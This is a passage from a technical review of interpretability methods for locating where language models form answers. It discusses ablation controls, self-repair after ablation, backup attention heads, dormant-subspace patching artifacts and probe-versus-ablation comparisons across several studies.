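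These numbers don't transfer to language models, because MambaVision isn't a pure transformer and Kousar and Zia left its MLPs in place, whereas skipping a language model's layer removes both attention and MLP. The attention-only classifiers are more similar to language models, and they had significant content effects in seven and eight of their 12 blocks. There is no good reason to assume that a language model's ablation profile is mostly positional.

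The result can also depend on how damage is measured. In log-probability, nearly every MambaVision-T block had a detectable content effect, though none exceeded about 0.1 nats, or roughly a 10% change in probability. Kousar and Zia attribute these effects to shifts in confidence, because the rank of the correct class changed about equally under real and null ablations. An onset test based on probability would count such shifts as damage, so it might detect content where a test based on accuracy would not.

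The nulls also fail to match the size of the resulting state, even though they match the size of the disturbance. Suppose the state has length 10 and includes the layer's write, which has length 3 and is at right angles to the rest. Skipping the layer leaves a state of length √91, or about 9.5. Adding a random disturbance of length 3 instead usually gives a length of about √109, or 10.4. Normalisation then enlarges the other layers' contributions when the layer is skipped and shrinks them when the random disturbance is added.

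Random directions may also be too weak a control. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. At one late layer, they shifted the attention output on the reworded question towards its value on the original. This restored the correct answer in 13 of 27 failures, while matched random directions restored it in none of 108 attempts. An earlier version of the intervention had shown no clear benefit across all questions, but they settled on the revised rule before testing it on new ones.

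In a follow-up with the answer options reordered, Hu and colleagues matched both the size of the change and the size of the resulting attention output. The real direction fixed 16 of 37 failures, random directions fixed none of 148, and directions borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter fixed 10 of 148. The borrowed directions are a harder test because they can push towards the right letter without containing any information about the question being tested.

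In the Hanoi example, a researcher could replace layer 15's write with its write from another question about a capital. This swap needs rescaling because it typically moves the state about √2 times as far as mean ablation does, since both writes differ from the average and their deviations combine. A control can also use real parts of the same state. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, adding features to the set one by one until the removed vector is as long as the one under test.

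### Hooks, floors and ceilings

No control helps if the code ablates the wrong component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) identifies such a mistake in an existing program for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, each producing 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs.

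To remove one head, the program has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication that mixes the heads. The faulty hook, a piece of code that changes activations as the model runs, zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which removes a little of every head. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the faulty hook and a corrected one correlated at only 0.057, and their top-five lists of important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

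Skipping a whole layer avoids this mistake, but a hook on the attention module alone would leave the layer's MLP running. Huang wrote automated tests to check that the corrected hook zeroes exactly the intended numbers and that removing it restores the original output. Equivalent tests for onset estimates would check that skipping layer L at only one position makes h_L equal h_(L−1) there and leaves h_L unchanged at every other position.

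Accuracy can fail to show damage even when the hook is right. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. GPT-2 got 99.5% right on this task but 0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on the additions.

When accuracy is near its ceiling, a model can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer. The average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A loss of 0.41 nats, the average effect of the heads Huang later selected, would lower that to 29%, and the right word could easily still rank first. Huang therefore used log-probability throughout.

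Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, encountered a floor effect in a 24-layer Qwen model that mixes ordinary attention with a variant that needs less compute. Removing the six ordinary attention layers lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 0.48 to 0.21, and so did removing six random layers. Perplexity still differed between the two ablations, at 625 without the attention layers and an average of 41,154 without the random ones.

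### Matched random draws

Even that average is misleading, because one of Borobia and colleagues' five random draws removed the first layer. Perplexity reached 204,370 in that draw and averaged about 350 in the other four. Removing the attention layers therefore did more damage than removing most of the random sets, although the average suggests the opposite. The first layer also changes the state by about twice the state's own size, compared with roughly half for a typical layer, so matching the number of layers removed doesn't control for their depth or the size of the change they make.

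Huang's controls match depth more carefully. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples, then measured their effects on the other half. Using separate examples matters because the largest effects in any sample are partly due to chance. On the held-out examples, the effects averaged 0.412 nats per head.

Huang then ablated 1,000 random sets of five heads, which did 0.029 nats of damage on average. Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, excluding the chosen heads, and these averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets did as much damage as the chosen heads. The layer-matched sets are the more useful comparison because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where general fragility could plausibly have explained the damage. However, these sets don't match the size of the chosen heads'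 outputs. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the effect could come from removing the heads' constant output.

It was less clear that GPT-2's chosen heads were specific to copying. Huang subtracted their effect on additions from their effect on copying and got 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. In a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27% of random sets equaled or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, and no random set matched it. GPT-2's chosen heads clearly matter more than most, but they may also matter for much besides copying.

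Layer-matched draws aren't possible in an onset test, because a model has only one layer at each depth. Neighbouring layers are the closest substitute, but they may differ from the tested layer in both fragility and size. A size-matched null is more useful here because it disturbs the tested layer itself.

### Removing the answer lowers the answer

If a method selects components because they push the answer's logit up, removing them will tend to push it down. The real ablation would then lower the logit more than even a well-matched random disturbance, without showing anything about how the model found the answer.

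Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested this objection in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They hid a fact in a long text and asked a question whose answer depended on the fact's meaning. Their method scores each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit when reading the hidden fact, minus what it adds when reading an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered a measure of overlap with the right answer from 0.401 to zero. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

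They then ablated the heads with the most negative scores. According to Gema and colleagues, these heads make equally large contributions to the answer's logit, but mostly from the surrounding text. Performance stayed close to its level with random heads removed, so the size of a head's contribution can't explain the damage by itself. The control is imperfect because a head also gets a negative score if it pushes against the answer when reading the hidden fact, and removing such a head wouldn't be expected to hurt performance. More convincingly, ablating the highest-scoring heads left the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts from memory intact.

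The same objection applies to late onset layers, since much of the damage from ablating them may be their direct effect on the answer's logit. With normalisation frozen, a researcher can subtract that direct effect from the total damage in logits to get the indirect effect. For "H", with its onset at layer 15, only layer 16 could use the onset layer's output, so there may be little indirect effect to measure. With an onset at layer 6, ten later layers could contribute to the indirect effect.

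## How do later layers hide or distort the effect of an ablation?

Ablating a layer changes the input to later layers, which changes their output. If the new output makes up for part of the missing contribution, the prediction score falls by less than the ablated layer contributed. This effect, called self-repair, can make a correctly identified onset layer look unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the difference between two changes in the answer's logit:

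self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the model's output logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Suppose that layer 12 adds 3 to the logit of "Hanoi" and layer 9 adds 1. When layer 12 is ablated, later layers restore 2.2 of the 3, but when layer 9 is ablated, they restore nothing. Ablating layer 12 then lowers the logit by 0.8, and ablating layer 9 lowers it by 1. Nguyen's test would count against an onset at layer 12, even though layer 12 contributed three times as much as layer 9 in the ordinary run.

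The small drop shows that disabling layer 12 would not stop the model from answering "Hanoi", but the layer may still have played a large part in producing that answer.

Measured self-repair can also combine two opposing effects. After an ablation, some later components can compensate while others perform worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If the two effects cancel, the drop equals the direct effect and the later layers seem not to have responded.

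### The Hydra effect

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair for whole attention layers and MLPs in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. The experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. It computed each component's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, then replaced the component's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

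For most layers and prompts, an ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, even though it removes the component's own contribution and may break later layers too. When the attention output at layer 18 was removed on one prompt, attention at layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs normally pushed the top token's logit down, and they pushed it down less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

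The total compensation is the sum of these changes over all later components:

CE = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

For attention at layer 23, a straight-line fit between the layer's direct effect and this sum explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation came from MLPs. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The earliest layers did not show this pattern because they had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

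If compensation removed 70% of every layer's effect, each layer's drop would shrink but their order would stay the same. But compensation varies with depth, which can distort an onset test. Layers near the top have few layers above them to compensate, so comparing a middle layer with a late one tends to favour the late one. Comparing tokens within a layer, as d_L does, is safer. If later layers offset a fixed fraction of that layer's direct effect, the differences between tokens shrink but don't reverse.

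A drop of zero is also ambiguous because a later component can either cancel or replace what an earlier one writes. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with a component that writes x and a later one that writes f, so that the output is x + f. In one case, f is always −x, so the output is zero whether or not the first component is ablated. In the other case, f is normally zero but supplies the missing value when x is absent. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, but that component normally supplies the output only in the second.

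Chinchilla 7B compensated for ablations even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This ruled out the popular explanation that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

### Normalisation and lost opposition

Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They found self-repair in several model families and traced part of it to two mechanisms.

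One is normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the final state, so the readout enlarges every remaining contribution. Let S be the size of the final state before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards. For a head whose output goes straight to the readout,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in size hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later component responded.

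The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The final state shrank on all of them under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and about 91% under resample ablation. They recommend either freezing normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. In many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values.

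In the other mechanism, a later component that was offsetting the ablated one subtracts less, as block 3 did in toy network A once block 2 was gone. If a head adds x to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though the neuron adds nothing to replace the head's contribution.

A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But these neurons differ between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

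The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Later components sometimes offset almost none of the ablation's effect and sometimes overcompensated, raising the answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already oppose or reinforce a signal in a normal run, in proportion to its strength. They argue that an ablation changes the signal by some amount the researcher didn't choose, and the later components' response changes with it.

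Ahmad and colleagues tested this on models judging whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, so that one was true and the other false. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The team calls these neurons the core.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the activation to

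a(λ) = m + λ · (a − a′)/2

The neuron keeps its ordinary value at λ = 1, has the same value for both statements at λ = 0, and takes the value it has on the partner statement at λ = −1.

For a later unit r, such as another neuron, E_r is its contribution to the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues measured it by replacing r's activation with its value on the partner statement, at the corresponding dose, and recording how far the right verdict's lead fell. They found that

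E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

where own_r is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and γ_r is how strongly that signal affects its contribution. A unit with a negative γ_r opposes the core and is called a counterweight. One with a positive γ_r passes the signal on and is called a relay.

Suppose own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.8. In the ordinary run the unit contributes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which counts against the right verdict. With the core's signal removed, it contributes +0.2. Both values come from the same linear function of the core's signal, but someone who saw only the two values might think the unit had switched on to replace the core.

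Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

A switch would also produce a nonzero slope, because its values differ at the two ends. Stronger evidence against a switch comes from intermediate doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A sharp switch would have fitted badly, though another smooth curve might have fitted as well as a line.

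### Where ordinary ablations land

Setting the core neuron to any value v gives it the dose

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement, 3 on its false counterpart, and 4.5 on average over other prompts.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −4 | +4 |
| 4.5 (mean ablation) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
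| 4 (midpoint of the pair) | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation on the true statement pushes the neuron far beyond its value on the false one. On the false statement, it makes the usual signal four times as strong, which could make the model more confident in the right verdict. Neither result shows what happens when the signal is absent.

Mean ablation comes closer here, but it can also be far off. If another pair has activations of 4.1 and 3.9, replacing the first with 4.5 gives a dose of +5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 if the other prompt belongs to the same class and near −1 if it belongs to the opposite class, so the two are about equally likely on a balanced set of prompts.

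However, Ahmad and colleagues established the law only for doses between −1 and 1, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. A zero ablation with a dose of −4 is outside that range, so the law explains why its effect may be odd but can't predict how large it will be. They also tested only one kind of task, and measured only at the position where the model gives its verdict.

### Noise, or an uncontrolled dose?

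The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest, because the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights are the ones Rushing and Nanda found opposing a signal, and opposing it less once it disappeared. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also finds that later layers counteract earlier ones even without any ablation, several times on nearly every token.

Rushing and Nanda saw different amounts of repair on different tokens and inferred a messy process with several causes. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a fixed slope would also produce varying repair if each prompt received a different dose. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that it explains the variation in the earlier experiments, which used ordinary text. Most words in ordinary text have no partner with an opposite answer, so it isn't clear what the dose would be.

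Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below the earlier figure of about 30%. The figures may differ because the studies changed different parts of the model. Changing the activations of one or two neurons doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, but removing a whole head's output often does. Skipping a layer is an even larger change, so an onset test shouldn't assume that normalisation is negligible.

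The single-cause account would fail if some component had no coupling to the signal in the ordinary run and became active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their law is well supported for true-or-false verdicts but is still a conjecture as a general theory of self-repair.

### How much of the loss gets repaired

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated several sources of repair in the task with Mary and John. Some attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its logit. Later "copy-suppression" heads lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. After ablating retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues divided the effect on the right name's lead over the wrong one as follows:

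H = D − R − B − N

- H is the drop in the lead.
- D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads.
- R is the reduction in copy suppression.
- B is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute.
- N is the remainder, which comes from normalisation.

The terms add up by definition, so the equation can't be evidence for any explanation, but it does show where the repair comes from. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten top retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Other components supplied 0.51, weaker suppression supplied 0.32, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14 or so.

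They then checked whether these responses mattered by holding the responding heads at their ordinary outputs during the ablation. The table shows the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with values in logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in the lead | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
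| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the ablation slightly increased the right name's lead. The retrieval heads would therefore look useless in an ordinary ablation test, but almost the whole loss in the lead appeared once the other heads could no longer respond. In the large model, most of the loss reached the output even when the other heads could respond. The same attribution could therefore fail an ablation test in a small model and pass it in a larger one from the same family, without being more accurate in the larger model.

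The small model has more suppression to lose, which explains part of the difference. Its copy-suppression heads normally remove about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final lead, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter model.

The logit lens may help predict this. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead peaked at intermediate layers and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. The stronger form of Nguyen's test focuses on tokens whose probability rises and falls with depth. Later layers may be suppressing those predictions, so ablating the onset layer could weaken the suppression and hide the damage. The evidence linking this pattern to suppression comes from one task, though, and Gupta and colleagues didn't manipulate the rise and fall to test whether it caused the suppression.

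### Finding the backups

Ablating one component at a time can underestimate the importance of a main component, because its backup compensates, and of the backup, because the main component is still there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for backups by ablating the main components first.

They worked with GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where earlier research had identified three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method scores each remaining head u by

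score(u) = (effect of removing u after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

The effect is how much the output distribution changes. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, no matter how important it is.

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. To test whether any damage of the same size would reveal the backups, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, loss of performance and change in output. The AUC fell to about 0.40. Freezing normalisation raised the original AUC from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that rescaling was hiding the backups, not creating the result.

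The eight highest-scoring heads also helped maintain the lead after the main heads were removed. Holding them at their ordinary outputs reduced the lead by another 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread.

The 94% overstates the method's precision. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads were known backups, and average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.56. The method also requires the user to specify which components to remove first. On other mechanisms, its scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

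As a group, the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. Their response also grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. This fits the dose account reasonably well, and Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed their law, all as counterweights. Neither experiment rules out that a head with no initial role could take over.

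### Removing several layers together

Whole layers can also share a task. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model's only error is one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they identified a few late MLP layers that pushed towards the sign the model wrote. They then removed the component of those layers' outputs along a "sign direction" in the residual stream.

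Applying this ablation to one layer at a time changed little, except in Llama's final layers. Applying it to five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead in Llama by 4.25 logits on matrix determinants and 7.09 on integration by parts, and in Qwen by 2.52 on determinants. Each of these held-out effects was larger than that of any of 40 random sets of five layers. An onset test limited to single layers would have missed most of the effect.

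Agarwal and colleagues read the contrast as a sign of self-repair, but the layers' effects may simply add up. If five layers each contribute 0.85 logits, removing them together lowers the lead by 4.25 without any layer compensating for another. Evidence of compensation requires a joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops. Gong and colleagues found this when they removed the main heads and their backups together, which did 1.9 times the damage of removing each separately. Kousar and Zia found the same pattern in groups of image-classifier blocks.

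Removing a group of layers had almost no effect in Mistral and Phi. Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi's resistance partly to redundancy across about 15 late layers, but mean-ablating its 15 most credited layers lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. Redundancy among those layers therefore doesn't fully explain the resistance. Mean ablation may have preserved part of the signal, since a layer that pushes towards minus on most prompts also does so on average. The attribution may also have missed the layers that matter.

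### When a patch has too much effect

Self-repair makes an important layer look unimportant. Patching only part of an activation can have the opposite effect, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a small network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3

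The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Now run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It changes the output because variation in the first unit now activates the second, a pathway that the network never uses on its own. The patched direction therefore only appears to be where the network stores its input.

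The same thing happened in GPT-2 small with an MLP that seemed to play little part in the Mary and John task. Swapping the MLP's whole hidden activation increased the original answer's lead by 8%, but swapping it along one direction, found by optimisation, cut the lead by 46.7%. The MLP's output matrix ignores part of that direction, so that part had no route to the output. If the direction were genuine, removing that part should have left the effect unchanged. When Makelov and colleagues removed it, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a better-supported direction in the residual stream, the same check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

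A large effect from a single direction isn't enough to diagnose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the better-supported direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and mentions a reply arguing that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. An onset test, though, is meant to show what the model normally does, so swapping a layer's whole write is safer than searching for a direction that changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues also found that some edits to a model's stored facts can work through a dormant pathway, so a successful edit at the onset layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

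Patching and ablation can disagree even without dormant pathways or self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows why for a model whose output is the sum of its components' contributions. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Zeroing it changes the output by the size of its contribution on one prompt, which can be larger or smaller than that difference.

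In a version of Khemais's example with two components, each contributes −0.5 on one prompt and +1 on another, and the sign of the sum decides the answer. On the first prompt the sum is −1. Patching in either component from the second prompt gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which flips the answer. Zeroing either component instead gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged even though neither component responds to what happens to the other.

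Real components interact, since removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais found that the additive model predicted ablation results less well when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. The first 14 ablations seemed to show a cutoff between good and bad predictions, but it did not hold in the other 25. The additive example is therefore useful as a caution when interpreting a disagreement between patching and ablation, but it can't predict how large the disagreement will be.

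### How to test for compensation

The simplest check is to measure how later layers respond. For each ablation, a researcher can take each later layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit in the ablated run and subtract its contribution in the clean run, using the clean run's normalisation for both. This needs no extra passes through the model. If ablating layer 12 removes 3 logits of direct contribution and later layers add 2.2 in response, the answer's logit drops by only 0.8. That small drop doesn't show that layer 12 is unimportant, because the later layers made up for most of what was removed.

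To test whether a later layer's response to the ablation matters, the researcher can repeat the ablation with that layer held at its clean output, then do the same with a layer that barely responded, for comparison. If every later layer were held fixed and normalisation were frozen too, the drop in the logit would equal the ablated layer's direct contribution, so the test would only reproduce the attribution it was meant to check.

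Ablating at several strengths shows how later layers' contributions change as the ablation grows, which a single ablation can't. For the Hanoi question, one could move layer 12's write a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the way to its value on the question about Japan, and record each later layer's contribution at every step. A steady change would suggest that the response was already present in the ordinary run, while a sudden one would suggest a backup that switches on. Because the Japan question is a real prompt, the write also stays between two values that the model produces naturally. For one token in a 100-token prompt, testing four strengths at all 16 layers takes 480 single-position layer runs, compared with 1,600 for the clean pass.

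Searching groups of layers takes more compute than testing single layers, but pairs are manageable. A 16-layer model has 105 pairs if the last layer is left out, and testing them all takes about 1,000 single-position layer runs for one token. If removing layers 12 and 14 together causes a much larger drop than the sum of their separate drops, each may be compensating for the other. This comparison should use logits or log-odds, since drops in probability needn't add up even when the layers don't interact.

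Ablations of larger groups of layers need to be compared with ablations of random groups of the same size, preferably at similar depths. The groups also shouldn't include every layer above some point, because ablating all of those layers would just reproduce the logit lens. The result of ablating a group supports a claim only about the group. If the prediction fails when layers 10 to 14 are ablated together but holds when any one of them is ablated alone, the test identifies a band of layers rather than an onset at layer 12.

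## Do the layers where an answer is readable match the layers where ablation hurts?

The two sets of layers match in some experiments but are up to 13 layers apart in others. The experiments differ in what they read from the layers and how they disturb them, so counting matches and mismatches would mean little. Some of the matches follow almost automatically from the method. The clearest mismatch shrinks considerably if we use the first layer where the answer is readable instead of the layer where it is most readable.

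### A warning from fact editing

Doubts about this kind of match go back to work on editing facts. Causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method behind Zhang and Nanda's noise experiment with the Eiffel Tower, was used as a guide to where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a layer with a large tracing effect is also a good place to edit the fact. According to Jiang's summary, the layer that causal tracing identifies doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

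The result shows that restoring a layer's activations can recover a fact even when that layer is a poor place to edit it. It doesn't directly concern the logit lens, because causal tracing and editing are both interventions. Later experiments have compared interventions with readings.

### Probes and ablations across depth

Jiang compared how readable the answer is with how much ablation hurts at every layer of three small pretrained models: two Pythia transformers and a Mamba model. Jiang first fine-tuned each model on artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a string of brackets and reports at each position how many are still open. In another, called parity, it reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In a third, it gives the combined result of a series of permutations.

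To read a layer, Jiang trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the layer's state. The probe does much the same job as a lens here, because the answer it looks for is also the model's output. To intervene, Jiang removed the one direction in the state that the probe relied on:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is a vector of length 1 along that direction. The table shows the resulting damage, as a percentage of the model's accuracy above chance, with the standard deviation over four fine-tuning runs. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 11 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 in the other two models.

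| Model and task | Layer with the most accurate probe | Damage there | Layer with the most damage | Damage there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M, brackets | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 |
| Pythia-160M, permutations | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

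On the bracket task, the most readable layer differs from the layer where ablation does the most damage in every pretrained model. Jiang concludes this without limiting it to brackets, but it doesn't hold for parity or permutations, where both peaks in Pythia-160M are at the last layer, although the damage there is small. The bracket results also vary a lot between runs. In Pythia-410M, the standard deviation of the damage is larger than its average, so four runs aren't enough to locate the damage peak reliably.

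The size of the gap also depends on comparing peak layers. An onset estimate is the first layer where the answer is readable, and in Pythia-160M the bracket probe is at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onwards. Jiang points out that choosing the best of several almost equal layers is close to arbitrary, so for other experiments Jiang used the shallowest layer whose probe came within half a percentage point of the best.

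By that rule, the bracket answer becomes readable between layers 6 and 10 in Pythia-160M, depending on the run, and between layers 20 and 23 in the Mamba model. The ablation peak is at layer 7 in Pythia-160M, which is inside its range, and at layer 19 in the Mamba model, one layer below its range. An onset rule would have agreed with ablation much better than the probe's peak did. Jiang doesn't give the first readable layer for Pythia-410M, which has the widest gap.

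Jiang's ablation also acts on the whole state, not just on what one layer writes to it, so the peak at layer 7 doesn't show that layer 7 itself wrote the important part.

### The refit check

A more serious problem is that removing the probe's direction doesn't remove the answer. Jiang showed this by training a new probe on the ablated states. In a four-layer transformer trained on brackets, the original and refitted probes both had an accuracy of 1.000 at the first layer. In a four-layer Mamba model trained on parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 combinations of model, task and training run.

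Jiang explains this with a state that stores the answer y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe uses the first entry. Zeroing that entry leaves h′ = (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the model's later layers use the first entry, accuracy collapses even though the answer is still in the state, but if they use only the second, accuracy doesn't change.

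The answer is still present at that layer after the ablation, so a small drop doesn't show that the model can do without it there. A large drop shows that the model relied on the removed direction, but not that the layer had lost the answer.

Probing the ablated state takes one extra probe per layer and would also be useful in an onset test. If ablating layer 12's write barely hurts the prediction, the probe could show whether earlier layers had already written the answer.

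### Subspace erasure

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the answer more thoroughly. This method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then removed all the directions at once while the model ran, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

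Erasure reduced accuracy far more than single-direction ablation did. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports that removing one direction from the four-layer models reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Erasure reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. So the models did depend on the readable information, and the small drops from removing one direction were misleading. The contrast may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an appendix gives a single-direction drop of about 32% for a transformer on parity, and Jiang doesn't explain the discrepancy.

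Erasure is imprecise, though. In the four-layer transformer, it had to remove about 96 of the state's 128 dimensions to make parity mostly unreadable. On brackets, a probe still did better than chance after Jiang had removed 100 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones reduced the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 59%. The comparison is clearer with 32 dimensions, where erasure reduced that accuracy by 83% and random removal by 4%.

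In Pythia-160M, erasing parity lowered performance by 71% on average, compared with 2% for random directions, but the standard deviation was 35 points. The probe fell to chance within the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs. Even complete erasure only guarantees that a *linear* probe can't find the answer. In one run of the four-layer Mamba model, removing 23 directions brought the probe down to chance but did no damage, so the model presumably still encoded the answer in some other form.

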